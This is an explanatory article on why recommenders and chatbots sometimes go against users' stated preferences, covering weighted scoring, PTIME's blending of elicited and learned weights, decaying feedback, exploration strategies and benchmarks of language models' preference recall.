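# When learned recommenders go against a user's stated preferences, and how they should explain it

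## What users say, what systems learn, and when the two conflict

A recommender selects or ranks options for a user, such as videos, shoes or meeting times. Most recommenders use both stated preferences, which the user gives directly through a setting, a button or a sentence, and learned preferences, which the system infers from the user's behaviour. The two often agree, but when they conflict, the system may show the user something she asked it to leave out.

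Suppose Alice types "no meetings before 10" into her scheduling assistant. The assistant confirms the instruction, and for a while every meeting it proposes starts at 10:00 or later. Some weeks later, she asks for an hour with two colleagues, Bob and Chris, and the assistant's top suggestion is Tuesday at 9:00. Alice hasn't changed the instruction, so to her the assistant seems to have lost or overruled it. Several different mechanisms could have produced that suggestion, and the fix depends on which one did.

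### How a recommender ranks options

Large recommenders usually work in stages. Google's *Recommendation systems overview*, a page from its machine-learning course, describes a common design with three. The first, candidate generation, narrows a huge collection to a smaller pool; on YouTube, it reduces billions of videos to hundreds or thousands. A more precise model then scores these candidates and selects about ten to display. The final stage, re-ranking, applies further constraints, and in Google's account the system removes items the user has explicitly disliked only at this stage.

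The scoring model uses features, which are recorded facts about the user and each option. For a video service, Google's *Scoring* lists watch history, language, country and time as examples of user features, and title and tags as examples of video features. The model combines these into a single number, such as the probability that the user will watch the video, and the system sorts the pool by that number. Google warns its students to choose the number carefully, because a model will learn whatever objective they give it, even one they did not really want. A model that predicts watching, for example, may give a high score to a video the user is likely to watch but does not want.

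The simplest score is a weighted sum. Each option gets a value between 0 and 1 on each criterion, each criterion has a weight, and the score is the total of weight times value:

score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ

Suppose Alice's assistant uses three criteria: whether the time of day suits her, whether the meeting gets its full hour, and what share of her colleagues can come. Bob and Chris are both free at 9:00 on Tuesday, but only one of them is free at 14:00. The weights below are made up for illustration.

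| Option | Time of day | Length | Attendance | Score with weights 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 | Score with weights 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 9:00 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Tuesday 14:00 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.65 |

The afternoon wins easily when time of day has the heavier weight, but 9:00 comes first when it has the lighter one. Both weightings allow an early meeting because the score treats Alice's instruction as a soft constraint, a requirement that the system may satisfy only in part. A hard constraint must hold. If the assistant had treated "no meetings before 10" as a hard constraint, it would have removed the 9:00 option before computing any score, regardless of the weights.

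### Why systems learn from behaviour at all

Recommenders can't simply do what users tell them, because users tell them very little. *Interacting with Recommenders* (Jugovac and Jannach, 2017), a survey of how people and recommenders exchange information, notes that a substantial fraction of users will not rate items at all. Rating takes effort now and improves recommendations only later, and users may not realise that the two are connected. Many systems therefore rely on implicit feedback, which is behaviour treated as evidence of preference, such as clicks, purchases, watch time and the option chosen from a list. According to the survey, implicit feedback often matters more than ratings in practice.

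*A Preference Model for Over-Constrained Meeting Requests* (Berry, Gervasio and colleagues, 2007) cites earlier research in which people were reluctant to tell a scheduling system their preferences fully and accurately unless the process took little effort and they saw the benefit, or unless somebody required it. Even willing users may not know their preferences well enough to state them, or the interface may give them no way to do so. Asking can also shape the answer, or even create a preference that did not exist before.

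Settings are also coarse. When Berry and colleagues interviewed managers, administrative staff and researchers about their calendars, some of the preferences they heard would fit on a settings page, such as no Friday afternoon meetings because of childcare, or no late meetings on carpool days. But the same people also considered a meeting's importance, its urgency, its host and how often it had already moved, and they differed considerably in how much weight they gave each factor. "No meetings before 10" leaves out all these factors. It may fully describe what Alice wants, or it may be shorthand for a rule with several exceptions that she would recognise at once if she saw them.

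Learning from behaviour can fill gaps in a user's stated preferences without asking her anything, but the behaviour has to be interpreted. Jugovac and Jannach point out that users of many recommenders have no way to object when a recommendation is out of date or based on a misinterpretation of something they did.

### PTIME, a calendar assistant that learned

The best documented early system of this kind is PTIME (Personalized Time Management), the calendar component of CALO (Cognitive Assistant that Learns and Organizes), which the research institute SRI built in the 2000s. According to SRI's *Artificial intelligence*, CALO was part of a five-year, $150 million programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency, with more than 300 researchers from 22 institutions. SRI later drew on the work to create Siri, which Apple bought in 2010. Berry, Gervasio and colleagues (2011) wrote in *PTIME*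 that the calendar was meant to "unobtrusively learn scheduling preferences" and adapt to the user over time.

Berry, Donneau-Golencer and colleagues (2017) note in *Evaluating intelligent knowledge systems* that PTIME, a scheduling assistant, can count as a type of recommender but, unlike a film recommender, has no fixed catalogue to choose from. It generates new options for each request, and the request may change as the user sees what is possible.

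The loop begins before any meeting is on the table. PTIME showed a new user a series of panels about her general preferences. In one of them she sorted criteria into four groups by importance. The full list had seven:

- the window of time for the meeting
- its duration
- overlaps and conflicts with other meetings
- location
- participants
- changes to existing meetings
- the preferences of the other people involved

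The software turned the user's answers into numerical weights. She could skip any panel, and if she skipped them all, every criterion received the same weight. If her answers contradicted one another, the software loosened or dropped some until the rest were consistent. It did this without consulting her, because Berry and colleagues judged that involving the user would add more confusion than it was worth. That was a defensible choice for a research system in 2007, but it meant that the stored preferences could differ from what she had entered, even before any learning took place.

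The user then makes a request. *Evaluating a Knowledge-Based Scheduling Assistant* (Yorke-Smith, 2018) gives the example "next tues afternoon with nigel and kim". PTIME translated this into soft constraints, so it could relax the time, the place and even the list of participants if no schedule satisfied everything. Its constraint reasoner then searched for schedules that scored well under the current preference model. It searched whole schedules rather than single slots because fitting in a new meeting could involve moving existing ones.

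PTIME typically showed the user about ten candidate schedules, a mix of high-scoring ones and deliberately varied ones. Berry and colleagues wanted the variety because any model of the user would be imperfect, and a list of only the highest-scoring schedules would hide the alternatives. PTIME labelled each option that relaxed the user's request with a short, plain-language summary of what had been relaxed. The user picked one, or rejected them all and revised her request. PTIME then updated its preference model from the choice and used the updated model to rank candidates for the next meeting.

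The score behind the ranking was at first a weighted sum like the one in Alice's table, covering only days and times. The 2007 version added terms for pairs of criteria:

F = Σ aᵢzᵢ + Σ aᵢⱼ min(zᵢ, zⱼ)

Here aᵢ is the importance of a single criterion and aᵢⱼ describes how two criteria interact. A positive aᵢⱼ means that the two are worth more together than separately. For example, a full-length meeting may be worth much more if the right people can attend. Seven criteria give seven single weights and 21 pair weights. These 28 numbers are a fair amount to learn from the meetings one user arranges.

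### Learning from one option chosen over another

PTIME did not ask users to rate schedules, and it did not interrupt them with questions. Its training examples were the selections themselves. When a user picks one schedule from a list of ten, she supplies nine comparisons, each between the schedule she chose and one she passed over. The learner looks for weights under which the chosen option outscores the rejected ones:

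score(chosen) > score(rejected)

Alice might have faced the same two options in an earlier week and taken the 9:00 slot. Compared with the afternoon, the early meeting scores a full point lower on time of day and half a point higher on attendance, so it scores higher overall only if half the attendance weight exceeds the whole time-of-day weight. This fails under the weights 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, since 0.15 is less than 0.5, but holds under 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, since 0.35 is more than 0.1. Her choice therefore moves the weights from the first set towards the second, though one choice would rarely move them all the way. PTIME used a ranking form of the support vector machine, a standard learning method, to find weights that fit the whole collection of comparisons as well as possible, even if some comparisons do not fit.

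The comparison doesn't record why she chose as she did. Perhaps Bob had a flight that afternoon, or perhaps she didn't care much and took whatever came first. In their own trials, where an acceptable schedule was usually among the first three on the list, Berry and colleagues suspected that people were taking the first acceptable one rather than the best one. If so, some of the nine comparisons express no preference, but the learner treats them as if they did. The method recovered a known set of preferences in artificial tests with consistent feedback, but the team had too little data from real users to show that it did the same for them.

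PTIME kept the weights it elicited from the user separate from the weights it learned, and ranked schedules by a blend of the two.

### The same arrangement in current products

Social media feeds now apply it at a much larger scale than PTIME did. X (2026), formerly Twitter, describes such a pipeline in the notes to its published feed code. The system first removes posts from blocked or muted accounts and posts containing keywords the user has muted. A model trained on engagement then estimates how likely the user is to take each of fifteen actions on each remaining post, from liking or replying to pressing "not interested", and the post's final score is a weighted sum of those probabilities. Muting a word is therefore a hard constraint. The notes mention "not interested" only as an action for the model to predict, though users who press the button probably understand it differently.

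Shops also combine stated preferences with learned ones. Jugovac and Jannach describe how Amazon explained its recommendations and let customers mark items that it should stop taking into account. Music services use skips and replays as well as a listener's requests to hear less of an artist. A learning thermostat has a programmed schedule and a record of people's manual adjustments. Conversational assistants with memory may store both what a user asked them to remember and details drawn from earlier chats, and the two can conflict when the user asks a new question.

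### What counts as a violation

A violation is an output that goes against a stated preference the user has not withdrawn, whatever the cause. The 9:00 proposal at the top of Alice's list is an example.

An ordinary bad guess doesn't violate a stated preference. If the assistant offers Alice Friday at 16:00 and she dislikes late Fridays but has never said so, it has guessed wrongly, but it had no instruction to follow and has no override to justify. Better data or a better model would help. It is also not a violation if Alice deleted her rule last week, forgot that she had done so, and now objects to the early slot.

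The case is harder when Alice has left her rule against early meetings in place but accepted three of them in a month. The definition used here does not count behaviour as withdrawal, so the rule still stands, though a good human secretary might well conclude that she had dropped it. If behaviour counted, a system could explain away any conflict by declaring that the user had changed her mind, and whether she had is usually the point in dispute. The 9:00 proposal is therefore a violation, but not necessarily a mistake, since it might be the most useful thing the assistant could have shown her.

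The wording of the instruction also matters. "No meetings before 10" rules out a 9:00 slot anywhere on the list, while "I'd rather not meet before 10" allows one in tenth place, and perhaps even in first place if everything else is worse.

The assistant may put the 9:00 slot at the top of Alice's screen for any of four reasons, and the screen may look identical in each case. Her recent choices may have outweighed her earlier instruction, as in the arithmetic above. The assistant may have been exploring, which means showing an option other than its current best guess to learn from her response. The instruction may have been a poor record of what she wanted, because she worded it too broadly, her circumstances changed or the software stored it wrongly. Finally, there may have been no time after 10:00 that worked for all three people, or another aim, such as meeting Chris's preferences, may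 have taken priority over Alice's preferences.

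## When recent behaviour outweighs an earlier instruction

PTIME could put a 9:00 meeting at the top of Alice's list with every part of the software working as intended. Berry and colleagues blended her elicited and learned weights with this formula:

F′(Z) = α·A·Z + (1 − α)·W·Z

Z is the list of feature values for a candidate schedule, A is the list of elicited weights, and W is the list of learned weights. A·Z is a weighted sum like the one in Alice's earlier table. The blending weight α is the share of the final score that comes from what Alice said, ranging from 0 (only her behaviour counts) to 1 (only her statements count).

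Berry and colleagues proposed decaying α over time, so that the learned weights count for more the longer a user stays with the system. A stated preference would then lose influence even if the user never withdrew it.

### When the ranking flips

Take two features, whether a slot respects Alice's morning rule and how soon it is. On the panels she put the rule first, so A = (0.8, 0.2). Her choices since then have favoured early dates, so W = (0.2, 0.8). The 9:00 slot breaks the rule but is the soonest available, which makes it (0, 1). An afternoon slot later in the week keeps the rule and scores (1, 0.3). The blended scores are:

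- 9:00 slot: 0.2α + 0.8(1 − α) = 0.8 − 0.6α
- afternoon slot: 0.86α + 0.44(1 − α) = 0.44 + 0.42α

The two slots' scores are equal when α = 0.36 / 1.02, or about 0.353. If α starts at 1 and falls by 10% with each interaction, so that α = 0.9ⁿ after n interactions, the 9:00 slot first scores higher after the tenth interaction.

| Interactions | α | 9:00 slot | Afternoon slot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.200 | 0.860 |
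| 5 | 0.590 | 0.446 | 0.688 |
| 9 | 0.387 | 0.568 | 0.603 |
| 10 | 0.349 | 0.591 | 0.586 |
| 20 | 0.122 | 0.727 | 0.491 |

The numbers and the decay rate are illustrative, and the example holds W fixed so that only α changes. In PTIME itself, W changed with the user's choices. If Alice kept picking afternoons over mornings, the learned weights would come to reflect her rule, and the flip might never happen.

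The scores change gradually, but Alice sees only the order of the list. To her, it looks as if the assistant followed the rule nine times and then stopped for no apparent reason.

How firmly she stated the rule affects only when the ranking flips. The elicited weights favour the afternoon slot by 0.66 and the learned weights favour the 9:00 slot by 0.36, so the ranking flips when α falls below 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.66). A larger elicited margin lowers this threshold and delays the flip. But if α keeps shrinking towards zero, any opposing learned margin, however small, eventually decides the ranking unless the rule is a hard constraint.

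The same α also applies to everything Alice has said. If it shrinks with every interaction, ten lunch bookings weaken her morning rule as much as ten early meetings would, even though lunch bookings are no evidence of how she feels about mornings.

### Evidence with a half-life

Another common arrangement puts statements and behaviour on a single scale and discounts both by age. Engineers choose a half-life, the time in which a piece of evidence loses half its weight:

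current weight = original weight × (1/2)^(age ÷ half-life)

Say a video service counts an explicit rejection of a topic as 5 and a view as 1, and halves both weights every 14 days. After 28 days the rejection has halved twice, to 1.25, so two new views outweigh it. Two new views would have been enough from about day 19, when the rejection fell below 2.

The rejection starts out with five times the weight of a view, but the user makes it only once, while her behaviour keeps adding new evidence. One view a week is enough to outweigh it in three weeks. On day 21, the rejection is worth 1.77 and the three views together are worth 2.21. Time away from the service doesn't change the balance by itself, because all the old evidence shrinks at the same rate.

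Mathematical papers usually write the same rule with a discount factor γ, a number just below 1, and weight each past event by γ raised to the power of its age. Agarwal and Brown (2024), in *Online Recommendations for Agents with Discounted Adaptive Preferences*, use it to model how a user's past selections shape her tastes, not how a recommender stores them, but the arithmetic is the same. They call 1/(1 − γ) the effective memory horizon, which is roughly the stretch of history that accounts for most of the total weight. A 14-day half-life corresponds to a γ of about 0.952 per day and a horizon of about 21 days. Agarwal and Brown count age in rounds of choice rather than days. A recommender's designer must also choose a unit, because counting age in interactions makes a heavy user's instructions fade faster than a light user's.

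A time window is a cruder version, in which an event counts fully until it falls outside the window. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, a public description updated in June 2026, lists many such input signals, including how often the user scrolled quickly past a friend's posts in the last 7 days, how long she spent on status updates in the last 14, and how often she engaged with sports content in the last 30. Some windows are as short as two hours. These signals measure behaviour, so they don't show how long an instruction lasts, but they do mean that much of what the feed's models receive about a user is recent.

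### Sequence models and the latest session

Some recommenders learn to favour recent behaviour during training, so they have no half-life or blending weight for it that an engineer could look up. A sequence model, for example, predicts a user's next action from their past actions in order, much as a language model predicts the next word.

A shopper who has just looked at three tents is far more likely to click next on a sleeping bag than on another pair of the running shoes she bought in spring. Most shopping sessions are similarly continuous, so a model that relies heavily on the last few actions will predict the next one well. Training rewards accurate prediction, so the model can learn to give older actions less weight without anyone deciding that it should.

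A limit on input length can also remove an earlier instruction. If a model takes the latest 200 actions and a user produces 50 a day, a "not interested" press drops out of the input after four days unless the engineers store it elsewhere. Until then, it is one event among 200, and the model learns how to use it from what other users did after similar presses. If people who reject one diet video often watch another that week, a model trained to predict watching will learn to give the press little influence.

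### Feedback that platforms let expire

Facebook's "Show more" and "Show less" buttons change the ranking score of a post and similar posts only "temporarily", according to both Meta's *New Ways to Customize Your Facebook Feed* (2022) and the 2026 description of the feed. Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* uses the same word for suggested posts, which can come from accounts the user doesn't follow. Meta uses the word without giving a number of days, so a user who presses "Show less" can't tell from it when the effect will end.

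Other controls on the same feed work differently. Unfollowing a person stops their posts from appearing. Snoozing stops them for a while, and the user can end or extend the snooze. Hiding a post removes it permanently but only "helps to minimize" similar ones. "Hide" is therefore a hard constraint on one post and a soft constraint on similar posts, but a user could easily take it as a firm instruction about both.

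Threads, Meta's text-based network, sets an explicit time limit on written requests. A user writes a public post beginning "Dear Algo" that says what she wants to see more or less of, and the feed adjusts for three days, according to Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026). 9to5Mac reported that Meta was positioning the feature for short-lived moments such as live events, breaking news and avoiding spoilers. Three days is a sensible length for those uses, but it works much less well for someone who never wants to see a subject again.

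What a user sees after a request's three days are up depends partly on her behaviour. Connor Hayes, the head of Threads, said in Technology Magazine's *How Meta's Dear Algo Makes 'Your Algorithm Work For You'* that the three-day limit might change, and that engaging with a lot of the requested content should teach the main algorithm to keep showing it. A request for more basketball can therefore have a lasting effect if the user engages with many basketball posts while it is active. A request for less of something doesn't produce this kind of engagement. If it works, she sees few of the unwanted posts and has little opportunity to scroll past them, so the main algorithm may have learned almost nothing by the time the request lapses.

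Facebook also began accepting written requests from users in October 2026. Trattner (2026) reports in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* that recommendations can change within the same session, but that Meta combines the request with its existing signals. PTIME blended Alice's panel answers in a similar way. Even after a full reset on Instagram, the system starts personalising again from later interactions, which can bring back an interest the user wanted gone.

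### Preferences that get lost in a long conversation

A chatbot built on a large language model may not compute a ranking score, but it can still go against an instruction that remains in its input. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of this called PrefEval. A simulated user expresses a preference early in a conversation, such as a dislike of jazz. The conversation then turns to unrelated subjects, using exchanges from real chatbot logs. At the end, the user asks a question, such as what to do in New Orleans, for which a generic answer would probably violate the preference. The test has 1,000 pairs of preference and question, each in three versions, one that states the preference explicitly and two that only imply it. Another language model judged the answers, and the team found errors in 5% of the 200 verdicts it checked by hand.

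Most of the models the team tested followed the preference less than 10% of the time after only ten turns, or about 3,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The team also tried adding one sentence that reminded the model to consider the user's earlier preferences. On questions about restaurants for travellers, the share of answers that followed the preference was:

| Model | 10 turns | 10 turns, reminder | 300 turns | 300 turns, reminder |
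|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 45% | 2% | 2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 91% | 9% | 5% |
| o1-preview | 50% | 98% | 14% | 98% |

The reminder doesn't repeat the preference, so Gemini's jump from 7% to 91% means that after ten turns the model could find the statement but had not applied it. At 300 turns, about 103,000 tokens, the same reminder didn't help Gemini or Claude, which suggests they could no longer find the statement. OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons at length before answering, could still find it.

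Reminders also led to new kinds of failure. In the two models whose errors the team categorised, some answers included the correct preference but then recommended something that violated it, while others included a made-up preference that the user had never expressed.

Distance did not steadily weaken a stated preference, though. When Zhao and colleagues scattered preferences on other topics through the conversation, the model they tested followed the first preference more often. They suspect that each new preference drew the model's attention back to preferences in general. PTIME's formula cannot produce this effect, because α only shrinks.

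Newer models have the same problem. In *Towards Natural Personalization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested models including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro with histories of 2,000 to 247,000 tokens. They varied how the user expressed each preference, from a direct statement to scattered remarks about experiences over several sessions. Performance fell significantly as histories grew longer and as preferences became less explicit. Multiple-choice questions also inflated the scores, because the models could sometimes spot the right option as the odd one out without knowing the preference. When the researchers asked about one option at a time, scores fell closer to chance.

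Language models can also make the opposite mistake and keep following a preference the user no longer holds. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) uses six months of generated conversation for each of 360 simulated users. Some of a user's preferences changed after a life event, which the user mentioned without stating the new preference. For instance, one user who liked Socratic discussion became a chief executive and then wanted direct frameworks. Each question had five possible answers, and where a preference had changed, one of them matched the old preference.

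The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% of the questions correctly. When the models erred on a changed preference, they picked the outdated answer 29.2% of the time on average. This is only slightly above the 25% expected if errors were evenly spread, but all 25 models exceeded that level. They also did badly on unchanged preferences, where accuracy was only 2.7 percentage points higher on average, so stale preferences explain only part of the low scores. Some of the questions may also be ambiguous. When Li and colleagues gave three people the old preference and the conversation about the life event, the majority picked the intended new preference on 87% of a sample of 60 questions.

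Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, scored 28.5% and 63.5% on a further test of 200 questions when given the full history. Cutting the history down to the relevant conversations did not help. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change, rather than leaving it implied by a life event, raised their scores on the shortened histories by 22 and 11 points.

The 25 models also didn't simply follow the latest or most frequent evidence. In most histories the user expressed the new preference more often than the old one, yet the models' choices were largely independent of how often each appeared. This makes a chatbot harder for a designer to predict than PTIME. A designer can calculate how quickly an instruction loses weight in a feed with a 14-day half-life, but a chatbot may ignore an instruction from ten turns ago and keep applying another for months after it is out of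 date.

### Should a stated preference fade?

Designers had good reasons to let stated preferences lose weight over time. People's tastes change, and few users go back to update their settings. A rule that Alice set when her children were small may still be in place after they have left home. If the system gives that rule full weight for ever, she gets worse suggestions and may not remember the rule that causes them.

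Data on real people give a rough idea of how often preferences change. To calibrate their simulated users, Li and colleagues followed 160 people for 13 weeks. Participants named an experience they had planned for the next two weeks and rated six preferences it might affect, then rated them again afterwards. After 17.5% of the 470 events in the analysis, between two and five of the six ratings had changed by at least three points on a seven-point scale. That is a lot for two weeks, although participants had picked preferences they thought might shift. The changes were also sudden and followed particular events. A half-life, by contrast, reduces the weight of every preference at the same rate, including the large majority that no event has disturbed, and is slow to respond to the few that have changed overnight.

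Berry and colleagues had another reason to let the elicited weights fade. In their initial evaluation, those weights correlated only weakly with users' "true" preferences, and the team could not show that they did better than random weights. The learned weights were equally unproven with real users, so the evaluation gave little reason to trust them instead.

The main objection to decay is that an instruction differs in kind from a click. A click is evidence of what someone wants, and Trattner points out that this evidence is ambiguous. A person may finish a video because she enjoys it, because it frightens her or because she is checking whether it is true. Such evidence should lose weight as it ages. Trattner gives the example of someone who spends two weeks reading about an illness while a friend waits for test results. The results are reassuring, but the feed may keep showing her material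 about the illness. Decay would help this reader because her past behaviour should lose influence.

An instruction can become outdated, but the passage of time alone doesn't make it less binding. Whether the user's taste has really changed is a separate problem. Trattner argues that a request to stop recommending something should have a defined effect, because if the system treats it as one more signal, the user can't tell when it might stop working. He accepts that softer requests such as "show less" can stay adaptive, provided their meaning is clear.

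PTIME's formula doesn't make this distinction. Some of what Alice told PTIME described her own priorities, such as that location mattered more to her than duration. People are often wrong about their priorities, so it is reasonable to let their later choices correct the description. But "No meetings before 10" is a request, and the formula uses a single α to reduce the weight of requests and descriptions at the same rate. This is most unfair when the assistant is following the request, because Alice is then seldom offered an early slot that she could turn down, and she has no reason to repeat an instruction that the assistant appears to be following.

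## When the system shows an option in order to learn

An assistant that follows Alice's morning rule gathers almost no evidence about mornings, because she can accept or refuse only what it offers. The same problem affects any option a recommender leaves out. Suppose the assistant offered her Tuesday afternoon ten times and she accepted six times. It offered Wednesday afternoon once, when she had a dentist's appointment, and she declined. The recorded acceptance rates are 60% and 0%, so an assistant that always offers its current best guess will keep offering Tuesday. Alice might prefer Wednesday, but her responses to Tuesday offers won't correct the Wednesday figure.

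A recommender usually improves its estimates through exploration, which means showing an option other than its best guess and learning from the user's response. Showing the best guess is called exploitation. Researchers call the problem of dividing opportunities between the two the multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler facing a row of slot machines with unknown payouts.

### Three common methods

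The simplest method is ε-greedy choice. On each request, the system shows its best guess with probability 1 − ε and picks at random from all the options with probability ε. If ε is 0.1 and these two afternoons are the only options, the assistant would offer Wednesday on 5% of requests.

Upper confidence bound (UCB) methods add a bonus to each option's average, and the bonus is larger for options the system has tried less often. A standard version, UCB1, ranks options by

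average + √(2 ln N / n)

where n is the number of times the system has shown this option and N is the number of times it has shown any option. After the eleven offers above, Tuesday scores 0.60 + 0.69 = 1.29 and Wednesday scores 0 + 2.19 = 2.19, so the assistant tries Wednesday again. If Alice refuses twice more, Wednesday falls just behind, at 1.31 against 1.32, and the assistant returns to Tuesday for the time being.

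Thompson sampling keeps a range of plausible acceptance rates for each option. For each request, the system draws one value at random from each range and shows the option with the highest draw. If the assistant began by treating every acceptance rate as equally likely, it would now show Wednesday about 19% of the time. That percentage would fall if the user refused Wednesday again and rise if the user accepted it.

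UCB and Thompson sampling usually waste fewer offers than ε-greedy choice because they concentrate on options whose value is still uncertain. This becomes a problem when the user has excluded an option. As long as the assistant obeys Alice's rule, n for 9:00 meetings stays the same while N keeps growing, so the UCB bonus for 9:00 keeps rising. Unless something else blocks the early slot, the bonus eventually becomes large enough that the assistant breaks the rule and offers a 9:00 meeting.

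### How soon random choices break a rule

Consider a video page with ten slots. The system fills each slot at random with probability 0.1, and a fifth of the candidates belong to a category the user has excluded. Each slot then has a 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 chance of showing an excluded video. The chance that a page contains at least one is

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%

Over twenty pages there are 200 slots, and the chance rises to 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%. The calculation assumes that the slots are independent and that the system's ordinary choices never include an excluded video. Lowering the rate of exploration helps less than one might expect:

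| Chance that a slot is random | 1 page | 5 pages | 20 pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 64% | 98% |
| 5% | 10% | 39% | 87% |
| 1% | 2% | 10% | 33% |

In the top row, 2% of slots go to excluded videos. At that rate, a user is more likely than not to see one by her fourth page, and will see about four in twenty pages on average. A 2% rate sounds tolerable to an engineer, but the user can't tell that the videos were drawn at random, so she may reasonably conclude that the exclusion doesn't work.

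### Exploring only among permitted items

The system can avoid these violations by removing excluded items from the pool before it picks anything at random. It can still explore 10% of the time, and exploration will never show an excluded video as long as the system recognises which videos belong to the category. In the three-stage design that Google teaches, the system removes disliked items during the final re-ranking, so any exploratory items that engineers insert after that stage bypass the filter.

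The restriction means the system can no longer experiment to find out whether the exclusion still fits. If Alice's childcare arrangements change and she would now welcome a 9:30 meeting, the assistant won't discover this by offering one. Nor will it learn this way about any exceptions she always had in mind, such as calls with an overseas client. It could still notice if she booked an early meeting herself, or it could ask her. It can also still experiment with everything she hasn't excluded, including days, rooms and meeting lengths.

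A trial with a home robot suggests that a system can still learn under such limits. The robot, ElliQ, offers older people activities such as games, conversations and health check-ins. Its makers had already limited how soon and how often it could repeat certain activities. In *Learning User Boredom Constraints in Sequential Recommender Systems*, Zvi and Kaminka describe working with the company to give 34 users a version of UCB1 that could choose only activities within those limits. Users accepted 61% of its suggestions after two weeks and 68.9% after eight, compared with 64.7% for the robot's existing hand-written rules.

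The bandit therefore started out worse than the hand-written rules and overtook them as it learned. Zvi and Kaminka credit the limits with much of the success, but the trial had no group without them, so it can't show how much they contributed. The company also applied the same limits to everyone, rather than taking requests from individual users, who might have changed their minds.

### PLIANT and the list of near-identical meetings

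The problem took a different form in PTIME because it showed many options at once. Its preference learner, PLIANT, used active learning, in which the learner helps choose its own training examples. Berry, Gervasio and colleagues report in *Mixed-Initiative Issues for a Personalized Time Management Assistant* that PLIANT scored schedules on features such as the day of the week, the start time and how fragmented the day became. It learned from which of the listed schedules the user chose, so the selection of schedules for the list also determined which comparisons it could learn from.

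In 2005, PLIANT's developers used simulated users to compare several strategies for filling the list. A greedy strategy showed the schedules with the highest current scores. Others gave some of the places to schedules that the system might learn more from, which left the user with somewhat weaker immediate options. The system learned fastest with the greedy strategy.

This is consistent with the story of Alice's Wednesdays, because a greedy list is less restrictive than a single greedy offer. A list of ten schedules includes nine that are not the system's best guess, and the user can pick any of them. Comparisons between close contenders may also be especially useful for working out which schedule belongs at the top.

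Simulated users make such experiments possible because researchers know their true preferences and can measure how close the learner gets. Weber and Pollack (2005), in *Simulating users to support the design of activity management systems*, built one for a calendar tool and gave it preferences about features such as a meeting's importance and the preparation time available beforehand. But a simulation can easily miss how people react to a list. Someone who takes the first acceptable meeting, as PTIME's users may have done, gives much weaker evidence of their preferences than a simulated user who always picks the best.

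In actual use, the greedy strategy could list the same meeting at 9:00, 9:30 and 10:00, because nearly identical schedules had similar scores. This didn't help a user who was unavailable that morning, and a choice among the three taught the learner little beyond the user's preference about half-hour differences in start time. For Alice, two of the three would also have broken her rule.

Berry and colleagues wanted the list to include the most desirable schedule, offer choices that differed in kind, and help future learning. PTIME later mixed high-scoring and varied schedules as a compromise between these aims. Unlike ε-greedy choice, this mix did not depend on random draws, and the user could ignore a schedule she didn't want.

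In 2007, Weber and Pollack proposed changing the selection strategy from one request to the next. Their method measured the entropy of the available schedules, or how evenly they spread across different possibilities. If four schedules fall on four different days, the entropy of the day is 2 bits, and if all four fall on Tuesday, it is zero. When the available schedules varied widely, the method chose ones that differed from each other, which could reveal broad preferences, such as whether the user preferred mornings or afternoons. When the schedules were much alike, it chose ones that helped the system learn finer distinctions. In their experiments, this balanced efficient learning and user satisfaction better than any fixed strategy they tested.

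### Exploration, diversity and promotion

A system may show an unexpected item for reasons other than learning, such as diversity or promotion. *Exploring Exploration in Recommender Systems* (Dingjan, 2020) defines exploration as recommending items the user is less certain to like, in order to learn about their preferences. Diversity is how much the items in a set differ from each other. A list with one morning meeting, one afternoon meeting and one video call is diverse even if the assistant knows exactly how much Alice likes each of them. Promotion means showing an item because it benefits someone other than the user, such as an advertiser or the platform.

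One way to distinguish exploration from variety and promotion is to consider what would happen if the system stopped learning. An exploratory 9:00 slot would lose its purpose, because the system would no longer learn from Alice's response. A 9:00 slot included for variety would still give her another choice, and a promoted slot would still benefit whoever had paid for it. All three look the same on the screen and violate her rule, but they need different remedies. For example, turning off exploration would not affect a diversity rule that requires one morning option in every list.

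The distinction also matters in research, because a study may measure diversity and describe the result as exploration.

### What exploration gains and costs

When a system explores, some users immediately get suggestions they don't want, such as an item they skip or a meeting they refuse. The better recommendations that result come later and often go to other people. If a video service shows a new video to 1,000 users and 50 of them love it, the service can then recommend it to thousands of similar users who took no part in the experiment.

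This makes the long-term value of exploration hard to measure, even for a large platform. A platform can turn off exploration for a random group of users and compare them with everyone else, but a fair test has to keep the two groups' training data separate and run long enough for the gains to appear. If both groups receive recommendations from the same model, the group without exploration benefits from improvements that come from training on the other group's responses, without experiencing the drawbacks of exploration. The test then underestimates the value of exploration.

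In *Modeling User Exploration Saturation*, Ayiku, Emebo and Osei (2026) looked for the point at which more exploration stops helping a user. They ran four standard recommenders on existing records of about a million film ratings from 6,040 people and 19 million plays by 1,000 users of the music service Last.fm. For each list of recommendations, they measured how widely it spread across categories and whether it contained the item the user went on to choose. On the music data, one recommender did steadily worse as its lists became more varied, while another improved at first and then levelled off. On the film data, results changed less as variety increased. Users with short histories tended to stop benefiting from more exploration sooner.

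That last result would create a dilemma if it held up, because new users are the ones a system most needs to learn about. But there are several reasons to be cautious. Ayiku and colleagues did not deliberately vary exploration, and they measured something closer to diversity. Their records show what people chose without seeing these recommendations, so an unfamiliar song that someone would have loved counts as a miss. They also defined saturation as the first step up in variety that brought no improvement. A user with few records will often show no improvement at an early step simply because there are too few successful predictions to count.

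Zvi and Kaminka's second experiment shows how long exploration can take. They wanted the robot to learn how soon each user would accept the same activity again, instead of relying on the company's limits. To find the shortest acceptable gap for each activity, the algorithm tries different gaps, roughly halving the range of possibilities each time. It then treats that gap as a hard constraint and learns how much the user likes the activity.

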